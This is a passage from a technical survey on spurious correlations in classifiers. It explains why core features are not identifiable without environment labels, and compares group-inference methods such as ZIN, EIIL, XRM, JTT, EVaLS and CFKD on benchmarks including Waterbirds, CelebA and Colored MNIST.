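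$$P_\theta = P_{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; \psi(\theta) = \psi(\theta')$$

More data can't make up for a lack of identifiability. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 cannot work out the first number, however often they hear the sum. An extra assumption can help, for example that the two numbers are equal.

### Two explanations for the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example in which the core feature is not identifiable. It has a label and two features with two values each. In the terms of Colored MNIST, the features are a digit's shape, which matches the label 75% of the time, and its colour, which matches 85% of the time. Half of the examples come from each of two environments, but nobody recorded which. Two different processes could have produced these data:

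- **Shape is the core feature.** The label follows the shape, with 25% random errors in both environments. The colour then copies the label 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2.
- **Colour is the core feature.** The label follows the colour, with 15% random errors in both environments. The shape then copies the label 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2.

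Multiplying these probabilities gives the share of each kind of example. For instance, if shape is the core feature, both features match the label in $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$ of the examples in environment 1.

| Features that match the label | Shape is core: environment 1 / 2 | Colour is core: environment 1 / 2 | Average in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.600 / 0.675 | 0.680 / 0.595 | 0.6375 |
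| Shape only | 0.150 / 0.075 | 0.120 / 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.200 / 0.225 | 0.170 / 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 / 0.025 | 0.030 / 0.045 | 0.0375 |

Both processes give the same averages. Each row also divides equally between the two labels, so the pooled data have the same distribution under both processes. Environment labels would show which feature is spurious, because only the core feature matches the label equally often in both environments.

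The choice of feature matters once the shortcut stops working. Suppose the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time in new data. A classifier that uses only shape then scores 75% if shape is the core feature and 10% if colour is. One that uses only colour scores 85% if colour is the core feature and 10% if shape is.

### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues prove that this example generalizes. They define core features as the direct causes of the label, because the label's distribution given its direct causes stays the same under outside changes to anything except the label. They assume the data come from a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and independent noise, and they don't restrict the form of these equations. Then, for any pooled distribution with a spurious feature, another model produces the same distribution but has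 one of the original model's spurious features as a core feature.

The proof swaps the roles of the features. For one core feature $x_v$ and one spurious feature $x_s$, the rules of probability allow two ways of writing the same distribution:

$$P(x_v)\,P(y \mid x_v)\,P(x_s \mid y, x_v) \;=\; P(x_s)\,P(y \mid x_s)\,P(x_v \mid y, x_s)$$

The right-hand side describes a process that draws the spurious feature first, computes the label from it and then generates the original core feature. We can write each step as an equation with suitable random noise.

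In Waterbirds, the swapped process would choose a background first. It would then assign the label "waterbird" to 85% of the water backgrounds and 1.6% of the land backgrounds, and paste in a bird that fits the label. This would produce the same mix of images as the real dataset. People reject this explanation because they know that the labels describe the birds, but an algorithm can't learn that from the images and labels alone.

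### The same test on both versions of Colored MNIST

Lin and colleagues tested several methods on ordinary Colored MNIST and on a mirrored version in which colour is the core feature. In both versions, the shortcut matches the label in 10% of the test examples. The pooled training data have the same distribution in both, so a method without environment labels should learn the same classifier from each, apart from random variation.

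This gives a prediction we can check against the published scores. Suppose a classifier recognises both features perfectly and follows shape in a share $q$ of the images where shape and colour disagree. Its test accuracy is then $0.10 + 0.65q$ if shape is the core feature and $0.85 - 0.75q$ if colour is. The last column gives the score that the same classifier would get on the mirrored version, calculated from its score on ordinary Colored MNIST.

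| Method | Shape is core | Colour is core | Predicted, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% | 80% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% | 72% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% | 19% |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% | 20% |

The three methods without environment labels come within about two points of the prediction. The same preference for shape therefore explains both EIIL's success on one version and its failure on the other. IRM does 65 points better than predicted because the environment labels let it learn a different classifier on each version.

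### Inferring environments from an extra variable

Lin and colleagues propose using a variable $Z$ that someone recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that takes only $Z$ and returns the probability that an example belongs to each of $K$ environments. It solves

$$\min_{\omega, \Phi}\; \max_{\rho,\, \omega_1, \dots, \omega_K}\; R(\omega, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega, \Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k, \Phi) \Big]$$

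Here $\Phi$ is the representation, $\omega$ is a classifier shared by all environments, and $\omega_k$ is a classifier fitted to environment $k$ alone. $R$ is the average loss, and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is the part of it that comes from environment $k$. The bracket is positive if a separate classifier does better than the shared one in an environment, which means the link between representation and label differs there. Like EIIL, ZIN looks for the division that maximizes this penalty, but it can't use the labels to form the division.

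The method needs two conditions. Let $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ be the conditional entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the quantities after the bar are known. The core features $X_v$ must satisfy

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \qquad \text{for every } \rho$$

Once the core features are known, the environment must therefore add no information about the label. For each spurious feature $X_s^k$, there must also be some division for which

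$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0$$

Every shortcut's link with the label must therefore change with the extra variable $Z$. Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN drops core features if the condition on core features fails, and keeps a shortcut if the condition on shortcuts fails. In a photograph collection, the time of day could be a suitable $Z$ if it affects the background but is not directly connected to the kind of bird. A variable that causes the label, or is caused by it, is unsuitable.

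Dividing the data by label violates the condition on core features. The environment then determines the label, so $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z))$ is zero, while $H(Y \mid X_v)$ is positive unless the core features predict the label perfectly. The table shows how much each division reduces uncertainty about the label in the example, with shape as the core feature. Reductions are in nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

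| How the data are divided | Reduction given shape | Reduction given colour |
|---|---|---|
| True environments | 0 | 0.010 |
| By label | 0.562 | 0.423 |
| By whether colour matches the label | 0 | 0.423 |
| By whether shape matches the label | 0.562 | 0 |

The true environments penalise only colour, and very lightly. Dividing by label penalises both features, shape more heavily than colour. The last two rows show how EIIL can succeed despite using labels. Its division exposes either colour or shape, depending on its first-stage model. So although Lin and colleagues' result shows that such divisions are not guaranteed to work, it does not show that they always fail.

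ZIN's guarantee is also limited to selecting among observed features or linear mixtures of them, and does not cover features that a neural network learns. It excludes core features that predict the label perfectly, as the bird almost does in Waterbirds. With such features, the environments cannot reduce uncertainty about the label any further, so adding the background to the representation incurs no penalty.

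### ZIN's experiments

In a simulation, the core feature matched the label equally often at all times, while the shortcut's match rate changed halfway through the period. ZIN received the time of each example. These are the lowest accuracies over four tests, in which the shortcut matched the label between 10% and 99.9% of the time:

| Core feature matches | Shortcut matches: first / second half | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM, true environments |
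|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% / 70% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 80% | 99.9% / 70% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 90% | 99.9% / 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 99.9% / 90% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

ZIN nearly matches IRM throughout. EIIL does worse than ERM only in the top row, where the core feature predicts the label better overall than the shortcut (90% against about 85%). EIIL's first-stage model probably relied on the core feature there.

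In a similar simulation with two map coordinates, the shortcut's strength changed along only one. ZIN's lowest accuracy was 77.2% with that coordinate and 16.8% with the other, close to ERM's 16.6%. When Lin and colleagues let ZIN form environments from the inputs and labels instead, it scored 58.9%, almost the same as EIIL's 58.7%. ZIN's advantage over EIIL thus came from the extra variable, not a better search.

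They also ran three tests on real data:

| Task and measure | Extra variable | ERM | EIIL | ZIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, highest test error (lower is better) | year built | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.48 |
| Smiling in CelebA, lowest test accuracy | seven other attributes | 47.6% | 50.5% | 67.3% |
| Land cover, accuracy in Africa | latitude and longitude | 58.3% | 64.8% | 66.1% |

The house-price models trained on houses built up to 1950 and predicted the relative prices of newer ones. ZIN also beat IRM, which used hand-made ten-year environments and had a highest error of 0.68. Adding the year built to EIIL's ordinary inputs did not help, so the benefit of the year built depends on how a method uses it.

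The shortcut in the CelebA task is gender. With one attribute, ZIN scored 47.6%, no better than ERM, and with four it scored 63.5%. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. The choice of attributes is questionable because they include high cheekbones and bags under the eyes. A smile can change how both look, which would violate the condition on core features. The experiment shows that ZIN can work with imperfect variables, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

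EIIL did well on land cover, where the models learned from satellite data outside Africa. It was only 1.3 points behind ZIN with location and 2.3 points ahead of ZIN with climate variables. Climate was a poor choice of extra variable because, as Lin and colleagues point out, it helps predict the land cover itself, which violates the condition on core features. They suspect that EIIL did well because its first-stage model had learned the shortcuts as intended, which can happen on a particular dataset even though it isn't guaranteed.

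### Choosing a bias openly

Pezeshki and colleagues accept the impossibility result and apply it to XRM. They note that checking whether inferred environments meet the condition on core features requires already knowing those features. They still defend XRM's bias against the feature learned fastest, because they think more complex patterns are more likely to stay reliable.

This is a reasonable defence, because all learning from limited data needs some bias and theirs is explicit. But it rests on the empirical claim that shortcuts are usually simpler than core features, and the standard benchmarks are poor evidence for that claim because their shortcuts tend to be simple. In *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert infer environments from an ERM model's representations and report results on Colored MNIST comparable to those of methods with environment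 labels, though they call the evidence preliminary. By the formula above, a classifier that scores 70% on Colored MNIST would score only about 16% on the mirrored version. A high score on one version therefore shows that the method's bias fits that version, but doesn't show that the method can tell which feature is spurious.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Later work adds assumptions to rule out the swapped explanation. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looks for ZIN's extra variable among the input features. Its method, TIVA, learns to divide the data using only features that are statistically independent of the label, and an algorithm can check that independence without causal knowledge.

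Suppose photographs taken at dusk show water more often, and the time of day is unrelated to the label, the kind of bird. If the background caused the label, the time of day would be related to the label through the background, unless another influence cancelled this exactly. TIVA assumes *faithfulness*, which means that such exact cancellations don't occur. The independence of time and label is then evidence that the background doesn't cause the label. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows models with exact cancellations.

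TIVA works only if the inputs include features that are independent of the label and reveal changes in every shortcut. The example with shape and colour has no such features, because both predict the label.

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) covers graphs such as molecules, in which one part of the graph is the core feature and another is the shortcut. Chen, Bian and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result and propose to avoid it by assuming *variation consistency*, which requires the core part to be either the better predictor in every environment or the worse one in every environment. They say that this resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but the numbers don't support that. If shape is core, it predicts the label with 75% accuracy in both environments, while colour reaches 80% in one and 90%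 in the other. If colour is core, it reaches 85% in both, while shape reaches 80% and 70%. Colour is the better predictor throughout, so both explanations satisfy the assumption, and they still produce the same data.

Their theorem therefore depends on its other premises. The size of the core part must be known, and dividing the graphs by a first-stage model's mistakes must separate the spurious parts well, which is again an assumption about what that model learns. Their method, GALA, did well in experiments with stronger and weaker shortcuts. When the core part had a strength of 0.7 and the shortcut 0.9, its accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 42.7% for ERM and 39.7% for EIIL. But no two of the four artificial datasets have the same pair of strengths with the roles exchanged, so the experiments don't test the case that the counterexample describes.

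*Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) recovers hidden environments in recommendation data, but it requires the right family of models and an observed context that changes the data in enough independent ways, much as ZIN requires a suitable $Z$.

Even known environments may not reveal which features are spurious. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives examples in which two sets of features are both invariant across two environments, and only a third environment rules one out. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) likewise needs environments that differ in the right ways, and must exclude cases in which spurious features exactly make up for missing core features. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that invariance singles out the direct causes of the label only under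 two separate assumptions. Without one, invariant sets can omit some causes, and without the other, they can include effects of the label.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use a number $\gamma$ to measure how far the shortcuts shift between environments. In their linear model, no amount of data can identify the core features if the shortcuts relate to the label in the same way in every environment. Under further conditions, the number of examples needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data required. One of their sufficient conditions requires at least one more environment than there are independent spurious directions. EIIL and XRM produce two environments, which would meet this condition only if there were a single such direction, though fewer environments can suffice when the shortcuts have a simpler structure.

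Even when the core feature is identifiable, there may be no practical algorithm for finding it. In some artificial problems, an exhaustive search would find the core feature from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm could. This result assumes that a related search problem is computationally hard. It also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that ordinary image datasets are this difficult.

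Zhou and colleagues suggest checking how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments before blaming the training method for a failure. This check can mislead when an algorithm inferred the environments from labels. For example, dividing digits by whether their shape matches the label makes shape's correlation with the label vary as much as possible, even if shape is the core feature.

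### What a practitioner has to know

Without environment labels, choosing EIIL or XRM requires a justified belief about what the first-stage model will learn, while choosing ZIN requires enough causal knowledge to find a suitable extra variable. None of these methods requires the user to identify the spurious feature, but accuracy on held-out data from the same mixture as the training data can't confirm that the belief is correct or the variable suitable.

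A few examples from changed conditions can be far more informative, even if they have only class labels. In the test sets of the two Colored MNIST versions, shape and colour disagree in at least 70% of the images. When they disagree, shape is right 96% of the time if shape is the core feature and 2% of the time if colour is. Two or three such images would be enough to choose between a classifier that uses shape and one that uses colour. But someone has to collect and label images from conditions where the shortcut no longer works, and those conditions may not occur until the model is in use.

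## Failures in practice from tuning, label noise, several shortcuts and missing groups

Group inference can fail even when the first-stage model relies on the shortcut as intended. Some of the largest drops in performance on the standard benchmarks occur when practitioners have to choose settings without group labels.

### Choosing settings by average accuracy

Liu and colleagues tuned three methods twice, once for worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once for average accuracy. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group.

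| Benchmark and tuning target | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | 75.9% | 78.0% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, tuned for average | 62.0% | 44.1% | 62.5% |
| CelebA, tuned for worst group | 64.4% | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| CelebA, tuned for average | 36.1% | 24.4% | 40.6% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three do worse than ERM does when tuned for the worst group (72.6% and 47.2%).

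Average accuracy hardly depends on small groups. The CelebA validation set has 19,867 images, and 182 of them show blond men. A setting that raises accuracy on blond men from 40% to 80% adds less than 0.4 points to the average, so a small loss among everyone else cancels it. JTT's good settings lower the average by much more, to 7.6 points below ERM's on CelebA. Choosing settings by average accuracy therefore favours those that make JTT behave more like ERM. Liu and colleagues also found that tuning for the average typically favours weaker penalties on large parameters and longer training. Both make memorization easier, which can leave JTT with an empty error set.

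Pezeshki and colleagues compared more methods with and without group labels on the validation set. These are worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds: with / without | CelebA: with / without | MultiNLI: with / without | CivilComments: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% / 75.0% | 77.2% / 53.0% | 70.2% / 57.3% | 50.3% / 42.2% |
| EIIL | 78.7% / 64.5% | 77.8% / 41.7% | 70.0% / 64.7% | 67.0% / – |
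| JTT | 86.7% / 71.2% | 81.1% / 48.3% | 72.6% / 65.1% | 64.3% / 51.0% |
| BAM | – / 89.1% | – / 80.1% | – / 70.8% | – / 79.3% |
| XRM | – / 88.1% | – / 89.1% | – / 72.1% | – / 72.2% |

Without the labels, JTT averages 58.9% over the four datasets, five points below ERM. XRM, which selects its twins by counting changed labels, averages 80.4%.

XRM's developers made this comparison, copying the other methods' figures from earlier papers that used different networks and tuning. They name JTT as the best alternative without labels, but in their table BAM averages 79.8%, almost the same as XRM. BAM's simple rule of stopping when the class accuracies are closest thus does about as well on these four benchmarks. How much performance drops without group labels is also uncertain. Learning from Failure loses three points on Waterbirds in this table and 34 in Liu and colleagues' experiment. "Without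 group labels" evidently covers several ways of choosing settings, some much worse than others.

### Two validation images per minority group

Group labels don't solve the problem if the validation set contains almost no minority examples. Delzer and Bender built small, heavily skewed versions of four image datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of each class, while in the asymmetric versions only one class is skewed. Every minority group has eight training images and two validation images. A fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was already small, and they left its groups unchanged.

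In Squares, the simplest dataset, the task is to classify a small square as dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. On the symmetric version, an ordinary network scored 97.5% on the validation set and 51.1% on a test set with groups of equal size.

Delzer and Bender chose most settings by average accuracy over the four groups. With two images in a group, one image moves that average by 12.5 percentage points. Suppose one model is right on 60% of a minority group and another on 40%. If their mistakes are independent, the worse model matches or beats the better one on two images 52% of the time.

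The table shows the average accuracy over the four test groups for two correction methods, deep feature reweighting (DFR) and group DRO. Each method was tested with true group labels and with labels that SpRAy inferred by clustering heatmaps.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR: true / inferred labels | Group DRO: true / inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1% / 52.1% | 61.3% / 64.2% |
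| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9% / 68.8% | 77.1% / 76.8% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5% / 54.0% | 56.3% / 59.6% |
| Tissue images, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% / 77.5% | 81.0% / 77.0% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% / 76.1% | 79.2% / 73.5% |

True labels help DFR on four of the five datasets, but even perfect labels improve it by only one point on symmetric Squares, where the shortage of minority images was a bigger obstacle than the missing labels. Group DRO does better with inferred labels than true ones on two datasets, and Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to the unreliable choice of settings.

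DFR was also at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on training images, to give every method the same data, although DFR's inventors recommend held-out images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of those training images correctly, so there was little loss left to reduce. Follicles was the exception, with 93 images per group and a starting accuracy of 81.6%, and DFR gained the most there.

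### Inferring groups in the validation set too

An algorithm that infers groups for training can also infer them for validation. Pezeshki and colleagues' ERM runs isolate the effect of the validation groups, because ERM ignores groups during training and the runs differ only in the groups used to choose settings. Averaged over seven datasets, worst-group accuracy was 58.3% with class labels as the validation groups, 60.1% with XRM's groups and 60.8% with human annotations. The results varied widely by dataset. On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy was 71.7% with XRM's groups and 64.2% with class labels. On CivilComments, it was 64.7% with XRM's groups, 67.2% with class labels and 74.0% with human annotations.

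Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, build a complete method, EVaLS, on inferred validation groups:

1. Train a network with ERM, or take one that somebody has already trained, and freeze everything except its last layer.
2. Split the validation set at random into two parts.
3. In one part, select the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss in each class, and retrain the last layer on them.
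4. In the other part, use EIIL to infer two environments and divide each by class.
5. Choose $k$ and the other settings by accuracy on the worst of these environments.

The high-loss examples stand in for the minority and the low-loss ones for the majority. If they matched the groups exactly, the retraining set would be balanced. If the minority made up 60% of the high-loss half and 5% of the low-loss half, its share of the set would be 32.5%, still far more than in most training sets.

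Inferred environments can be useful for choosing settings even if they don't match the true groups. Ghaznavi and colleagues measure the environments' *group shift*, the difference in the minority's share between a class's two environments, and report an average of 28.7 percentage points for EIIL. For example, if 6% of the blond people in a validation set are men, EIIL might split the blond people into one environment that is 30% men and another that is 1.3% men.

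| | Women | Men | All blond people | Environment with 30% men | Environment with 1.3% men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 91.7% | 78.5% | 94.3% |
| Model B | 90% | 85% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 89.9% |

Model A is more accurate on the whole class, but model B is more accurate on the worst environment, even though seven in ten people in that environment are women.

Ghaznavi and colleagues report that their method, EVaLS, achieves near-optimal worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars without any group labels. For MultiNLI and CivilComments, they present a version that still uses group labels to choose settings. The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence than it seems, because EVaLS retrains on validation images whose backgrounds are already balanced.

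They also tried an even simpler way of forming environments. They put a random linear layer on top of the trained network's features and separated the examples this layer classified correctly from the rest. This worked to some extent in several cases, evidently because the features contain so much information about the groups that even an arbitrary division can partially separate them.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) proposes uLA, a method that does not use the errors of an ERM model. uLA first trains an encoder by self-supervised learning, without class labels. It derives a proxy for the shortcut value from this encoder, then uses the proxy both to train the final network and to choose its settings. This presumably requires an encoder that represents the shortcut more readily than the core feature.

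The training step is a form of *logit adjustment*, which usually adds to each class score the log of the class's frequency among examples with the same shortcut value. Suppose the proxy identified Waterbirds backgrounds perfectly. On land there are 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, so the adjustment favours "landbird" by $\log(3498/56) \approx 4.1$. To classify a waterbird on land correctly during training, the network's own scores must favour "waterbird" by more than 4.1. Because the adjustment already accounts for the link between background and class, learning that link would barely reduce the training loss. At test time, predictions use only the network's own scores, without the adjustment.

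The paper reports that uLA competes with or outperforms leading methods that use shortcut labels to choose settings. But if the proxy describes the wrong feature, the same error affects both training and validation, so a high validation score doesn't rule it out. Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem implies that no validation rule based only on such unlabelled data can avoid this problem in every case.

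### Wrong labels in small groups

Mislabeled examples also end up in an error set, and when the minority group is small, they can outnumber the group's errors even if few labels are wrong. Suppose 1% of 10,000 bird pictures have a mismatched background, and annotators mislabel 2% of all pictures at random. That makes 100 mismatched pictures and about 200 mislabeled ones.

| Background | Recorded label | Pictures | Background rule |
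|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the bird | correct | 9,702 | right |
| Matches the bird | wrong | 198 | wrong |
| Mismatches the bird | correct | 98 | wrong |
| Mismatches the bird | wrong | 2 | right |

The error set has 296 pictures, and two thirds of them are annotation mistakes. In general, if the minority's share is $m$ and the rate of wrong labels is $\eta$, the share of the error set that consists of correctly labelled minority examples is

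$$\frac{m(1-\eta)}{m(1-\eta) + (1-m)\,\eta}$$

This equals one half when $\eta = m$, so the tolerable amount of label noise shrinks with the group.

The problem would remain even with perfect background labels. Groups depend on the recorded bird labels, so the recorded minority groups would contain the same 296 pictures. A model that recognised every bird would match the recorded labels on only 33% of them, while random guessing would match on 50%. Group DRO would then push the model to fit the wrong labels, and selecting models by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with the same noise would favour those that did.

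Oh and colleagues and the 2024 study of the two-stage method RAD showed the harm of label noise by adding wrong labels. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, instead corrected the labels of three species that the Waterbirds dataset wrongly lists as waterbirds: the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. The worst-group accuracy of Group DRO, which uses true group labels, rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, so correcting the class labels removed more than a third of its remaining worst-group error.

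Colored MNIST is a weak test of robustness to label noise, even though a quarter of its labels are wrong by design. In the results that Jo and colleagues list, JTT reaches 67.3% and GIC 72.2%, close to the 75% that a model using only shape could achieve. Both methods do well because the dataset's colours follow the *recorded* labels, so digits with wrong labels are no more common among the mismatched colours than elsewhere. In Waterbirds, the background depends on the actual bird rather than the recorded label, so wrong labels collect in the error set, unlike in Colored MNIST.

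Oh and colleagues address this by selecting uncertain examples instead of high-loss ones. The RAD study proposes spreading labels between nearest neighbours before the correction. This can introduce errors when the features depend heavily on the background, because the nearest neighbours of a waterbird on land may be landbirds on land, whose labels would overrule the correct one.

### Several shortcuts and weak ones

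Most inference methods divide each class into two parts. If the data contain two shortcuts, this division often captures only the dominant one. Ghaznavi and colleagues built the Dominoes Colored-MNIST-FashionMNIST dataset to study this problem. Each image has a photograph at the top that determines the label and a red or green picture of a digit or a piece of clothing at the bottom. The bottom picture's colour and whether it shows a digit or clothing are independent shortcuts.

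Suppose colour matches the label in 90% of the training images and the kind of picture matches it in 80%. The table shows how the training mix changes when the error set comes from each of two first-stage models. The first uses only colour, and each of its errors counts nine times. The second uses both shortcuts and fails only when both are wrong, and each of its errors counts 41 times. Both weights make colour uninformative about the label.

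| Shortcuts that match the label | Original data | Errors of the colour-only model repeated | Errors of the model with both shortcuts repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and kind | 72% | 40% | 40% |
| Colour only | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| Kind only | 8% | 40% | 4% |
| Neither | 2% | 10% | 46% |

With the colour-only model, the kind of picture still matches the label in 80% of the new sample, so the final model can rely on that instead of colour. With the other model, the match falls to 44%, and neither shortcut helps much. But nearly half of that sample is copies of the rarest 2%, which makes memorization more likely.

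Ghaznavi and colleagues provided labels for one shortcut, the kind of picture, but not for the other, colour. They report that methods with less group supervision were more robust to both shortcuts together, and that EVaLS did better than methods that used the known labels. This is plausible, because an ERM model's losses depend on every shortcut it has learned, whereas balancing the annotated groups corrects only one. But methods without labels can still do badly. On UrbanCars, which also has two shortcuts, JTT's worst-group accuracy was less than half of what Kappiyath and colleagues obtained by ranking examples.

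Real data may also contain shortcuts that arise by chance, especially in small samples. Delzer and Bender wanted SpRAy to separate tissue images by the colour cast of the hospital that made them. Instead, it grouped images partly covered by a black bar, which appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In a hair-colour task, SpRAy often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they had no labels for the accidental features. The clusters may still have revealed features that the networks used, and a practitioner with no particular shortcut in mind might have found them useful.

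A shortcut that is faint in the input can still dominate a classifier and be hard to recover by clustering. Delzer and Bender's version of CelebA for detecting smiles adds a small watermark in the corner that is usually bolder for smiling people. On the asymmetric version, the uncorrected network classified only 1.0% of its worst test group correctly, so it relied heavily on the watermark, yet SpRAy found no usable groups. On the symmetric version, SpRAy flagged 30 non-smiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six of them did, out of ten such faces in the data.

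Gender had a more moderate influence in the hair-colour task. The uncorrected networks correctly classified about 40% of their worst test group, and SpRAy found no usable groups in either version. An error-based method would also miss the correctly classified examples in that group. Jo and colleagues list weak shortcut signals among recently identified problems, citing *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025).

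SpRAy gave usable labels for five of the nine dataset versions and reliably accurate ones only for Squares. Standard clustering algorithms almost never recovered the groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, knowing which shortcut to look for. They doubt that somebody without this knowledge could reproduce the result. They say they know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy for finding groups, but they did not test JTT, EIIL, XRM or GEORGE. Their results therefore show how hard it is to find very small groups with heatmaps, but not how other inference methods would do on the same data.

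### Groups with no training examples

If the background matches the bird in every training picture, a model that uses only the background makes no training errors, and every minority group is empty. Reweighting can't help because there are no minority examples to upweight, and group DRO can't compute a loss for an empty group. The validation set may also lack minority examples. A random sample of 200 images contains no member of a 1% group about 13% of the time.

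The problem is easier when only some combinations are absent. Suppose the training set shows cones in blue and red, spheres in red and green, and cubes in green and blue, but no green cones, blue spheres or red cubes. Each colour occurs with two shapes, so colour only narrows the choice, and the network has to learn something about shape. It will recognise a blue sphere only if it applies what it learned from red and green spheres. Researchers call this *systematic generalization*.

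*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* includes a test of this kind that uses MPI3D, a dataset of images of simple objects, with some combinations missing from training. A model that relies on colour might classify a blue sphere as a cone. The paper reports that uLA was the only method in its comparison to improve consistently on ERM. This fits the way logit adjustment discourages the use of colour in all the combinations that do occur, since a network that relies less on colour should also do better on the missing ones. The improvement does not mean that uLA found the missing groups.

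When the shortcut matches the label without exception, the missing examples have to come from somewhere else. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), one of the methods that Delzer and Bender tested, generates them:

1. Use an image generator to change each picture slightly until the biased classifier changes its prediction.
2. Ask a teacher, such as a human expert, whether the true class has changed.
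3. If it hasn't, the change affected only a shortcut. Add the new picture to the training data with the original label.
4. Retrain the classifier's last layer on the enlarged dataset.

For a bird classifier, step 1 might replace the water behind a gull with trees. The teacher would still label the picture a gull, so the training set would gain a waterbird on land. Earlier work by Bender and others found that CFKD can reduce bias even when the minority groups have no examples. The share of changed pictures on which the teacher and classifier agree can also be used to choose settings without group labels.

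CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions in Delzer and Bender's study. On symmetric Squares, it raised the average from 51.1% to 94.5%, compared with 61.3% for group DRO with true labels. On the asymmetric tissue dataset, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The comparison favours CFKD because its teacher was a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on a version of the data with equal groups, which gave CFKD information about the core feature that the other methods lacked. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. In practice, an expert who can judge the altered pictures could act as the teacher, but this replaces group labels with another kind of human supervision.

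### Minority groups that change

A group can be present in training and still differ from the same group in use. A few dozen examples rarely cover everything that a group contains, and neither reweighting nor group DRO supplies the missing variety. To measure the effect, Jo and colleagues changed one minority group in each of three benchmarks:

- In Colored MNIST, they rotated the minority group's digits by 90° in the test set only.
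- In Waterbirds, the training images of waterbirds on land showed only waterfowl such as mallards, and the test images only seabirds such as gulls.
- In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in the training set and wore glasses in the test set.

They tested only methods that use true group labels. LISA is a form of selective mixup, and PDE starts from a small balanced set and expands it in stages. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the original and the changed data.

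| Method | Colored MNIST: original / changed | Waterbirds: original / changed | CelebA: original / changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% / 65.9% | 90.6% / 91.7% | 89.3% / 59.8% |
| LISA | 73.3% / 42.9% | 89.2% / 79.1% | 89.3% / 60.6% |
| DFR | 59.8% / 28.0% | 90.2% / 89.2% | 80.7% / 50.3% |
| PDE | 72.6% / 65.3% | 90.3% / 84.4% | 91.0% / 56.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 73.6% / 71.8% | 90.8% / 93.7% | 90.4% / 72.1% |

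Jo and colleagues' claim that existing methods collapse under such changes fits CelebA, where the four earlier methods lose between 29 and 35 points, but not Waterbirds. Group DRO seems to improve on Waterbirds because the changed version also corrects the three mislabelled species. Compared with its 94.1% on the corrected original, Group DRO loses only 2.4 points. The CelebA figures are less certain than they look, since few blond men in the dataset wear glasses.

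The experiment does not test JTT, GIC or other methods that infer groups. Its results are still relevant to them, because perfect inference would recover exactly the groups that the four tested methods already had. Better inference alone therefore could not prevent the loss on CelebA.

Jo and colleagues' repair is to train on slightly altered versions of each group. Let $z(x)$ be the network's feature vector for an example and $h_\theta$ its last layer. Their method minimizes

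$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in g}\Big[\max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell\big(h_\theta(z'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

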